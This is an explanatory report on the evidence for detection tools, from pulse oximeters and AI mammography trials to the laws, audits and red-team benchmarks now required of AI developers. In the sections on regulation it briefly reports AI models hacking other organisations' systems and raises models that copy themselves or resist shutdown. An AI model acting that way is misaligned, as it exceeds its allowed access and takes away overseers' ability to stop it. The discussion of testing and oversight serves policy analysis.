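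Still, 18% of the anaesthetists in the trial said an oximeter had helped them avoid a serious event or complication, and 80% felt more secure using one. The trial was large enough to detect a fall in complications from 9.5% to 8%, so a benefit of that size would probably have shown up. Patients without an oximeter did no worse on average, even though many of them presumably had low oxygen that nobody noticed. Correcting moderate dips in oxygen therefore seems to make little difference.

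### Why the trial did not settle the question

Oximeters plausibly prevent brain damage, because a brain without oxygen is soon harmed and an anaesthetist who knows about the problem can often fix it at once. This supports using them to catch the rare disaster, even if most of the drops in blood oxygen they detect are harmless.

Møller's trial was far too small to measure that benefit. Only seven deaths were possibly due to anaesthesia, three with an oximeter and four without. Four deaths among 10,490 patients is a rate of 3.8 per 10,000. Suppose oximeters really halved it to 1.9. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual statistical threshold, researchers need roughly this many patients in each group:

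7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)² = about 124,000

That is a quarter of a million patients, 12 times as many as Møller had. Patients at greater risk would be easier to study. One trial that Pedersen and colleagues include followed 1,219 patients recovering from heart or chest surgery. Eight of the 589 with continuous oximetry returned to intensive care with lung problems, compared with 27 of the 630 others. The numbers returning for any reason were closer, at 40 and 53, and 14 patients died in each group.

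Anaesthetists also saw deaths fall while oximeters were spreading. Eichhorn's 1989 study covered about a million operations at the Harvard hospitals between 1976 and 1988 and found 11 major accidents caused solely by anaesthesia. Only one happened after the new rules began in 1985. But the rules covered only roughly the last quarter of the period, when about three accidents would have been expected if nothing had changed. Islam and Auerbach note that the difference was not statistically significant.

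Other improvements came at the same time. The ASA standards also required an alarm in case the ventilator hose came loose, and they required a qualified person to stay in the room throughout the operation, which some anaesthetists had not been doing. Drugs and training were improving too. Islam and Auerbach cite an estimate of 5,000 American deaths a year from general anaesthesia in the 1970s and about half that in the 1980s. The lower estimate comes from a 1985 assessment, so much of the fall may have happened before the ASA adopted its standards.

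Eichhorn treats falling insurance premiums as a form of proof. Premiums for Harvard's anaesthetists dropped by 66% between 1986 and 1991, and he argues that insurers would not have cut them unless accidents had become rarer and less severe. This is reasonable evidence that anaesthesia became safer, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to the oximeter rather than the other changes.

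Researchers are unlikely to settle now whether oximeters save lives, because many anaesthetists in rich countries will not work without one. Pedersen and colleagues found no randomised trials published after 2006. Møller's team worked in well-run Danish hospitals, and the device might help more where staff are scarcer or less experienced. Adopting it was probably sensible, since it is cheap, carries little risk and could prevent a catastrophe, but anaesthetists are more certain that it saves lives than the trials justify.

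### Sweden's trial of AI for mammograms

Researchers have measured more than whether the newer mammography software marks known cancers. In the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), they randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal in Sweden. In the AI group, the software marked suspicious spots for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them would read it.

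*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that over two years, doctors diagnosed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the group screened with AI and 1.76 in the group screened without it. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers at screening and had 44% less reading to do.

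Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to test non-inferiority, meaning that AI is not worse than the old method by more than a set margin, in this case 20%. The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI passed. The true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial did not establish the 12% fall that many reports describe.

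The gain in sensitivity is stronger evidence, although it doesn't depend much on interval cancers. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, so the sensitivity figures imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been:

338 ÷ (338 + 93) = 78.4%

About two-thirds of the gain comes from finding more cancers at screening. According to Lund University, most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Doctors hope to catch this kind early, though some of them might never have caused harm. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of aggressive types, 43 compared with 59, but Gommers and colleagues present this difference as a description, not a tested result.

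Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a radiologist who was not on the team, lists other limits in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026). The trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. The researchers did not assess cost-effectiveness or long-term outcomes such as deaths.

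For American clinics, the main problem is that MASAI compared reading with AI to reading by two radiologists. Like Gilbert's trial of CAD, it had no group with one unaided reader, the usual American practice. The 44% saving in reading implies that the AI group had about 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of two, so most of those women had a single radiologist with AI. It is encouraging that this radiologist did at least as well as two without AI. But Swedish radiologists wrongly recall about 1.5% of women without cancer, compared with nearly 10% for American radiologists, so Americans might respond to the software's marks quite differently.

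### The American trial and the American market

An American trial, PRISM, is designed to make the missing comparison. UCLA Radiology's *UCLA leads $16 million PRISM trial testing the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a plan to include about 400,000 mammograms over two years at six medical centres in five states. A computer randomly assigns each mammogram to a radiologist working with an AI program called Transpara or to one without it. The radiologist makes the final decision in both groups. The researchers will mainly compare how many cancers are found and how many women are recalled, and later use cancer registries to count interval cancers. They will also survey radiologists about how much they trust the software.

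CAD's history is one of the reasons for the trial. Hannah Milch, one of the trial's leaders, says that CAD's promising early results did not carry over into practice, and that this time she wants the best evidence before everyone adopts the tool and insurers potentially pay for it. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, an American research funder, funds the trial. UC Davis Health, which is analysing the data, expects the results to inform decisions about insurance coverage.

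The formula from the oximeter example gives a rough idea of what PRISM can detect with 200,000 mammograms in each group. If radiologists find five cancers per 1,000 women without AI, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting an increase of about 13%. It should also detect quite small changes in the recall rate. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screens, are much rarer, at about 0.8 per 1,000 in American data, so AI would have to cut them by roughly 30% for the trial to have the same chance of detecting the change. PRISM could therefore show whether AI finds more cancers without many more false alarms, but it may not show whether AI reduces interval cancers.

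American clinics already offer mammography AI before it has been proven. *Who will pay for AI in health care?* (Palmer, 2026), an article in the health news outlet STAT, reports that insurers rarely paid for it at the start of 2026, so clinics usually charged patients $40 to $50. RadNet, a large chain of imaging centres, performs about 1.6 million mammograms a year and charges $40 for its AI programme. Roughly half of its patients accept, which brings in about $30 million a year, and its chief executive says the programme is profitable.

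Medicare never paid more than about $20 for CAD. These women are paying twice that for this software, though no large randomised trial has yet measured its effect on American screening. A patient is also less able than an insurer to judge the evidence. She must decide at her appointment, perhaps worried about cancer, and the clinic offering the software earns money if she agrees.

Charging patients does slow the spread, however. About half of RadNet's patients refuse the software, whereas Medicare paid for CAD under its later combined billing code as if every woman had used it. RadNet's 800,000 AI readings are only about 2% of American mammograms, although other clinics sell AI too. Pressure to change this is growing. Sarah Friedewald, a breast imaging specialist at Mass General Brigham, told a radiology meeting that it is unfair that only patients who can afford AI get it, and that AI products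 need billing codes. Ateev Mehrotra, a health policy professor at Brown University, would rather see whether hospitals buy AI with their own money, since that would show they thought it worth having.

American clinics are therefore adopting AI before American trials have shown whether it works, but the gap is smaller than it was with CAD. Gilbert's trial of CAD appeared only after most American clinics had adopted the software. PRISM's researchers can still find radiologists and patients for a group without AI. If insurers began paying for AI on every mammogram before the trial finished, that group would become harder to keep, much as a trial without oximeters is nearly impossible now.

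### What made some early bets better

These tools differ greatly in the consequences of a false alarm and in how long it takes staff to learn whether an alarm was right.

| Tool | Usual response to an alarm | When staff learn whether it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse oximeter | Check the breathing tube, give oxygen | Within minutes |
| Fetal monitor | Watch more closely, or deliver the baby quickly | Often never, because nobody knows how the baby would have fared otherwise |
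| CAD | Look again, perhaps recall the woman | After more tests, or a year or more later if the radiologist dismisses the mark |

Responding to a false alarm usually takes an anaesthetist about a minute. The patient may get some unnecessary oxygen, and frequent alarms can be distracting, but these harms are much smaller than those of an unnecessary caesarean, which an obstetrician may perform on a healthy woman with a healthy baby because of a false alarm. A tool that rarely helps can still be worth adopting if responding to it takes little time, does little harm and is easy to reverse.

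Quick feedback also lets people learn which alarms to trust. If an anaesthetist reconnects a hose and the oxygen reading rises, she knows what was wrong. But if a false alarm from a fetal monitor leads to an emergency caesarean, the obstetrician sees a healthy baby and can conclude that the operation was necessary, and so trust the monitor more.

A close link between the measurement and the harm helps too. Low oxygen directly injures the patient, while a fetal heart pattern is an uncertain sign of an oxygen shortage that only sometimes causes lasting damage. But a close link does not guarantee better outcomes, since Møller's patients did no better when staff detected far more low oxygen.

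MASAI also shows the value of testing software as part of the whole screening process. The researchers counted what happened after radiologists had seen the software's scores and marks, so the results include the effects of misplaced trust and ignored warnings. They also kept a comparison group while most women were still having ordinary screening. This approach lets a health system find out whether a tool works before everyone depends on it.

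These features are easy to pick out once the results are known, and a handful of tools is too few to test them. They are better used to judge how cautious to be than to predict which tools will succeed.

### How often early adoption goes wrong

Cases like these cannot show how often early adoption fails. Writers often cite CAD and fetal monitoring because the results were disappointing. A tool that spread early and worked as expected attracts less attention, and researchers may never run a trial of it. Even if 90 of 100 tools adopted early were useful, most published examples could still come from the other ten.

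Systematic counts are better, though they have a similar problem. *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), by Vinay Prasad and colleagues, reviewed ten years of articles in the New England Journal of Medicine and found 363 that tested an established medical practice. In 146 (40%), the practice proved no better than what it had replaced or than doing less. Another 138 (38%) supported the practice, and 79 were inconclusive.

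That 40% is not the failure rate of medicine as a whole. Researchers are more likely to test a practice that they already doubt, and a leading journal may prefer surprising results. Suppose that researchers had tested one established practice in five, and that every untested practice worked. The overall failure rate would then be:

20% × 40% = 8%

If the untested practices were as bad as the tested ones, the figure would be 40%. The count alone is not enough to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

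A larger search by Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019), *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals reveals 396 medical reversals*, covered just over 3,000 trials. The reversals amount to 13% of those trials, but this is not a failure rate either, because many of the trials tested new treatments that doctors had not yet adopted. Both counts cover medicine in general, including drugs and operations, and neither gives a separate rate for detection aids.

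The word "reversal" can also make the evidence sound more final than it is. Under a similar method, Møller's trial could count as a reversal of pulse oximetry, because patients with an oximeter did no better than patients without one. But the trial was too small to show whether oximeters prevent the rare deaths that led anaesthetists to adopt them.

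## How AI testing, red-teaming and monitoring are becoming required

Payment first drove the use of CAD, followed by custom and fear of lawsuits. AI developers are facing these pressures in almost the reverse order. The European Union and three American states have already passed laws on testing or disclosure, and six large companies have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors. Insurers and customers have only begun to set conditions.

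Some of these rules require a developer to use a tool, such as red-teaming before a release, while others only require it to report whatever testing it did. Very few require anyone to show that the tool works, so a company can comply with most of the rules by running tests that prevent no harm.

### Europe requires the tests themselves

The EU's AI Act has the clearest testing requirement. Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must conduct and document adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the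 market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The phrase "state of the art" makes this law's requirements depend on common practice. If the leading developers all adopt a new kind of evaluation, a regulator can argue that it has become part of the state of the art and that every other provider must run it too, even if nobody has shown that it is useful.

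In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that fills in the details. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, and a company that refuses has to show this some other way. Under the code's safety chapter, signatories bring in independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They also keep monitoring a model after release.

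The code comes closer than the Act to requiring proof. Signatories' evaluations must be scientifically valid and reproducible, and their safeguards must withstand deliberate attack. On the ladder of evidence, these requirements cover whether a tool works technically and detects known cases. Signatories do not have to show that their tests changed any decision or that fewer people were harmed.

### California and New York require disclosure

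AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says the American state laws rest on "transparency, safety frameworks, and incident reporting". California's SB 53, the first of them, took effect in January 2026. It covers frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses and reduces the risk of catastrophe. The developer must then follow that framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis written for California legislators. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played in them.

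The law requires each developer to run the tests it promises in its own framework and does not list any itself, so a developer's obligations depend on how much it promises. For example, a developer that promises to check whether a model can help with biological weapons must run that check. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. An earlier version of the bill would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year, but legislators dropped that clause. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

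In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the approach. Policymakers may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease that choice by producing evidence for later laws. Companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. Medicare paid a fee for CAD without requiring such reporting.

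Whether SB 53 produces useful evidence depends on what companies must report and who can read the reports. The law exempts incident reports from California's public records act, so outside researchers will see only the anonymised totals that the state's emergency office publishes each year. The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) found that SB 53 did not apply to the hack involving OpenAI. Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), signed on 18 September, asked officials for advice on widening the definition to include such cases.

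New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Large developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework. All frontier developers must publish reports on their models and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the statute's definition of catastrophic risk, which involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage. A developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury.

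These thresholds make the reports less useful as evidence, because disasters on that scale are rare, and so are injuries from a model that has escaped control. Near misses, in which a model does something dangerous but nobody is hurt, are more common and would be better evidence of whether monitoring prevents harm. New York also exempts its incident reports from public records law.

Fines in New York reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). For a developer right at the revenue threshold, the first fine would be at most

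$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2% of a year's revenue

and for a developer with $10 billion in revenue it would be 0.01%. The EU's ceiling for that larger company is 3%, or $300 million. New York is also still hiring the people who will enforce its law. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, wrote about the office's first full-time employee in September. In EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), the attorney general's new enforcement team dates from 17 November, six weeks before the law takes effect.

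### Illinois adds an annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in 2027. It follows the California and New York laws in most respects (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The main addition is that large developers must hire an outside auditor every year. State officials can read the audit reports, and developers must publish high-level summaries.

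The auditor has to report whether the developer substantially complied with the law, explain any important deviations, assess its internal controls in detail, and disclose the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. Because the audit checks compliance, a developer could pass by faithfully running evaluations that miss the dangers they are meant to find. Similarly, an auditor visiting a mammography clinic in 2005 could have confirmed that its radiologists used CAD on every film and always read the film first, as the FDA required. The clinic would have passed without anyone learning that the software was adding little.

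The audits must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In a letter that the Assembly committee quotes, however, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the field of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures and rules of professional conduct. These groups have an interest in describing the field that way because their members would have to pay for audits. But if they are even partly right, the first few firms to do this work will largely decide what counts as generally accepted.

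| Law | Must developers use the tools? | Must they report? | Must anyone show that the tools work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, evaluations and red-teaming | Yes, to regulators | Under the code, tests must be valid, but not proved to reduce harm |
| California SB 53 | Only as their own frameworks promise | Yes, partly in public | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No set list of tests | Yes, partly in public | No |
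| Illinois SB 315 | As their frameworks promise, plus a yearly audit | Yes, including audit summaries | No, the audit covers compliance and controls |

### California's plans for auditors

California has started to regulate AI auditors before requiring anyone to hire one. On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, under which the state will set criteria for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029 only registered auditors may carry out the audits that the laws cover, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Those audits assess the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Nine days later Newsom issued an order that set a deadline of 1 May 2027 for the criteria and apparently brought the register forward to 1 December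 2027.

The June draft of SB 813 was more ambitious. It described two levels of standard, and an AI system would have had to achieve "demonstrable outcomes" for safety to meet the higher one. The draft also allowed voluntary pilot programmes to test whether the standards worked. Both ideas are unusual in this field because they would have made someone look at results. But the higher standard would have been optional for developers.

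In his order, Newsom also asked officials to consider requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and having outsiders repeatedly verify that it works. A shutdown mechanism is easier to check than most safety tools, because an inspector can turn the model off and see whether it stops. That test would not show what happens when a model has copied itself elsewhere or is resisting shutdown.

In November, the officials recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They also recommended that the state be able to order an emergency shutdown and limit AI systems that design their own successors. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the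 legislature will decide whether to adopt these proposals.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a bill in Congress that would require large developers to hire a licensed verification organisation twice a year. The organisation would assess whether the developer's framework and risk monitoring were adequate, as well as whether the developer had complied. This goes beyond the Illinois audit, because a company can fully follow an inadequate framework.

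### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release.
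- An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

The accord creates no legal duty and sets no penalty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, though the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

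At a meeting on 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

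A company can therefore meet its end-of-year deadline by signing a contract. The auditor will arrive a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first it may have little to audit against. An experienced auditor could advise on the standards before the company adopts them, but helping to write them would make it less independent when it judges the results.

As written, the accord's third layer is stricter than the Illinois law because the auditor has to assess whether the controls are working, but "working" could mean several things. An auditor might confirm that a monitoring tool is on and sends its alerts to the right team, plant harmful sessions and count how many the tool flags, or investigate whether the alerts led anyone to prevent harm. Any of these checks might satisfy the accord, and the first is by far the cheapest.

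### From voluntary habit to legal text

Most of what these laws require began as voluntary company practices. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card describing the model's risks and the work of more than 50 outside experts who had tried to make it misbehave. That July, seven companies promised the White House to test their models internally and externally before release. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in December, each setting out what the company would do if a model became dangerously capable. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish similar documents.

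A year later, SB 53 turned both practices into legal duties. Large developers must now publish a framework, and any frontier developer can meet its duty to report on a new model by including the required information in its system card. The framework must describe how the developer takes account of industry best practice and uses outside evaluators. Legislators thus adopted documents that the industry had designed for itself, much as Washington's legislature defined doctors' duties by what other doctors do.

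This was a practical choice, since the companies knew far more about testing their models than legislators did. It also meant nobody had to establish whether system cards or frameworks had prevented any harm. Their main proven benefit is that outsiders can read what a company tested, compare it with other companies' tests and criticise the gaps, which they couldn't do when the results stayed private.

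Anthropic's position has changed, as the Assembly committee describes. In 2024 the company expected some form of outside testing to become a legal requirement, but said it was not obvious what would be "appropriate or effective today", and that the way to learn was to build a prototype and gather evidence about it. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory outside testing of powerful models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of AI research. He wrote that the government should block or reverse a release that fails to meet high safety standards, as it does with aircraft.

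Amodei's reason was that the dangers had become real, which is a good argument for urgency but little evidence that the tests are accurate. Greater danger does make an accurate test more valuable. It can also justify acting on weaker evidence, as anaesthetists did with the pulse oximeter, if the test is cheap and a false alarm does little damage. But blocking the release of a major model would be expensive, and a falsely reassuring result could be worse.

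Anthropic is also an interested party, because compulsory testing costs an established company less, relative to its size, than it costs a new one. R2 Technology hoped to shut out poorer rivals when it sought approval for CAD. Nothing shows that Anthropic has the same aim, and its proposal covers only the most powerful models, whose makers are mostly rich.

### What a court might make of testing

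An American court would probably judge an AI developer under the ordinary rule of negligence, rather than the rule for doctors. Following custom would then not be a complete defence, just as it was not for the owner of the tugs without working radios.

If a model helps someone commit a serious crime and a victim sues its developer, the victim's lawyer could show the jury rival companies' system cards, each describing a test the defendant never ran. Showing what other developers do would be easier than showing common practice was with CAD, when a patient's lawyer usually needed an expert witness to say what most radiologists did. A custom can also form much faster among AI developers. CAD took about seven years to reach three-quarters of Medicare's screening mammograms, whereas all six signatories of the White House accord could have an outside auditor by New Year's Day.

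A developer's own records may matter more than its rivals'. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide alleged that the company had squeezed months of planned safety testing into a single week before it released GPT-4o. Claims like this rest on comparing what a company planned or promised with what it did. Official investigations may also reveal testing records. California's attorney general opened a formal investigation into an incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and then subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

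Testing can also hurt the developer that does it. If testers report a weakness and the company decides it is minor, the report will look damning once someone exploits that weakness, much as a saved CAD mark could. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to test less or write less down. Laws that require testing and disclosure counter that advice, which is a reason to have them even while the tests are imperfect.

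Some legislators have proposed a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for a developer that passes an approved check. An early version of SB 813, from 2025, would have given developers of certified models a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. By June 2026 the draft had replaced that defence with a provision that nobody would be liable solely for failing to meet one of the new standards. A victim's lawyer could presumably still mention the standard to a jury. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill left unclear whether its standards were advice or "de facto regulatory benchmarks".

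Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, includes a limited safe harbour. A company has a defence against the attorney general if it discovers its own violation through testing, such as red-teaming. This rewards companies for finding violations, which is better than rewarding them just for running tests. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their products, on the sole condition that they publish model cards and design specifications.

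A safe harbour can make a certificate worth buying even if the checks behind it prevent nothing. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer has a 5% chance each year of a lawsuit that could cost it $200 million, and that a certificate lowers its chance of losing by 20 percentage points:

5% × $200 million × 20% = $2 million a year

The developer would gain from any certificate that cost less than that, and would prefer the cheapest and easiest one the courts would accept. This is the same calculation as the radiologist's, with larger numbers. Its result depends on what the certifier has to prove before a court will accept its certificate.

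### Insurers and buyers

No one pays AI developers for each test they run, the way Medicare paid clinics for each use of CAD. Insurers could create a similar incentive by charging less to companies that test their systems, or by covering only those companies. So far, many are instead reducing their exposure to AI risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude injury and damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies. A company whose policy has such a clause is not covered for those harms however well it tests, so the exclusion alone gives it no reason to use any particular tool.

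There is a market for separate AI insurance, and insurers that sell it can set conditions for coverage. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) both insures AI agents and runs a certification scheme for them called AIUC-1. An insurer that pays for accidents has a good reason to learn which tests predict them, and its claims records could eventually provide that evidence. That would require many insured systems and enough accidents to compare. Until then, an insurer has to rely on judgment and may settle on whatever test is easy to ask for. An insurer that also sells the certificate earns money from the test itself.

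In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to test any AI system that could seriously affect people's rights or safety before using it, and to keep monitoring it afterwards. An agency's preparations had to reflect the results it expected in the real world, and it had to stop using any system that could not meet the minimum practices. These duties fall on the agency that uses the system, not on the developer.

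Newsom signed an order in March 2026 tightening California's purchasing rules, and vendors who want state contracts now have to address risks including bias, civil rights violations and harmful content, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). A vendor can address a risk by describing its precautions, which is easier than showing that they work.

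Private companies could make a certificate a requirement in practice without any law. This has happened in computer security, where many corporate customers will not sign a contract with a software supplier until they have seen its SOC 2 report, an accountant's examination of how it protects data. AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants now offer a SOC 2 examination together with AIUC-1 certification, which includes technical tests of AI agents every three months. If large customers start to ask for both documents the way they now ask for SOC 2, suppliers will have to buy them. Purchasing departments will seldom be able to judge whether the tests are any good.

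### Firms that sell audits

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, so she profits if more companies need them. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), she praises the White House accord but objects that it does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

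Her examples are persuasive despite her commercial interest. An auditor might agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report, which customers might then take as approval of the whole system. Or the auditor might be judging controls it helped to design. Her remedies include minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties, and outside review of auditors' work. Established firms like hers would meet these requirements more easily than new competitors would. The requirements would also make audits more honest and consistent, but they would not provide evidence that audits reduce harm.

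An audit firm's incentives resemble those of a clinic that owned a CAD machine. The firm earns its fee whether or not its work prevents an accident. The developer usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor known for harsh reports may lose clients. Anthropic has suggested paying evaluators with government money or from a fund shared by several developers, so that no evaluator depends on the company it is judging. Under its proposal, evaluators would also have access to unredacted risk reports and the company's most capable models, and would be free to publish most criticism.

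Few companies have to buy these audits for now. Only a handful of developers exceed the revenue threshold in Illinois, and the accord has six signatories. The market would be far larger if lawmakers also required audits for businesses that use AI, as New York City has done for hiring software. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's auditing laws because the state would be setting its own rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws. Each organization has a commercial interest. The association represents many software companies that could face new costs, and OpenAI, which has already promised to hire an auditor, would gain if its competitors had to do the same.

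### The forces behind CAD and their AI counterparts

| Force that spread or sustained CAD | Counterpart for AI safety tools | Status in December 2026 | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA approval on indirect evidence | An agency that approves a test or monitoring tool before anyone relies on it | None yet. California will set criteria for auditors, not for their tools | Nothing |
| Medicare's fee for each use | A payment or discount for testing | No general counterpart yet. Some specialist insurers link cover to certification | Use |
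| A legal order to use the tool (CAD never had one) | EU AI Act, laws in California, New York and Illinois | In force in the EU and California. New York and Illinois start in 2027 | Use in the EU, mostly reporting in the states |
| Custom among radiologists | System cards, safety frameworks, the White House accord | Well established among the largest developers | Use and reporting |
| Fear of lawsuits | Negligence claims that cite poor testing, and safe harbours | Early. Texas has a limited defence, and broader ones are proposals | Use or reporting |
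| Buyers replacing old equipment with digital machines that could include CAD | Purchasing rules and certificates that customers expect | Growing in government, early among private buyers | Use and reporting |
| Manufacturers that profited from sales | Audit firms and sellers of certificates | A small market with few agreed standards | Use |

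## What tests and red-teaming can show about a model's safety

European law now requires developers of the most powerful AI models to test them, and California law requires them to publish summaries of their risk assessments. How much these laws protect people depends on what a good test result proves. AdvBench, a widely used public test, contains 520 harmful requests. A model that refuses all of them may be safe, or it may fail too rarely for 520 requests to reveal a failure.

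### What a clean result proves

Let p be the chance that the model gives a harmful answer to any one request. If the requests are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds for another, the chance of no harmful answers in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants to tell a worse model, with harm rate p₁, from a better one, with harm rate p₀. To do so she divides the worse model's chance of a clean result by the better model's, which gives the likelihood ratio:

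likelihood ratio = [(1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 means both models would pass equally often, so passing is no evidence for either. A ratio near 0 means passing is strong evidence for the better model. After a pass, the tester multiplies her earlier odds that she has the worse model by this ratio to get her new odds.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to 520 requests and a better model that fails half as often as the worse one. If the harm rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result gives

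(0.999 ÷ 0.9995)⁵²⁰ = 0.77

and if they are 1% and 0.5%, it gives

(0.99 ÷ 0.995)⁵²⁰ = 0.07

After the same clean result on 520 requests, a tester who started at even odds would still see a 44% chance that she had the worse model in the first case, but only a 7% chance in the second. The worse model in the second case fails 1% of the time, so it should fail about five times in 520 requests, and a clean result would be surprising. In the first case, the worse model fails only 0.1% of the time and will often pass.

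At the higher pair of rates, even one failure would be evidence that the tested model is the better one, because we would expect about five failures from the worse model and two or three from the better one.

The table shows how quickly a test of this size becomes less useful as harm becomes rarer. The last column gives the number of requests needed for a clean result to shift the odds tenfold from the harm rate in that row toward half that rate.

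| True harm rate | Chance of passing 520 requests with no failure | Clean requests needed for a tenfold shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 460,514 |

A cautious regulator might want more than a tenfold shift. Kaur considers one who starts at even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. This regulator should allow the release only once the odds that the model is unsafe fall to 1 in 100, which takes 915 clean requests at a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 items. Tests of this size can check for common failures but are far too small to check for rare ones. Help with biological weapons may be one of the rare failures, though nobody has measured its rate well.

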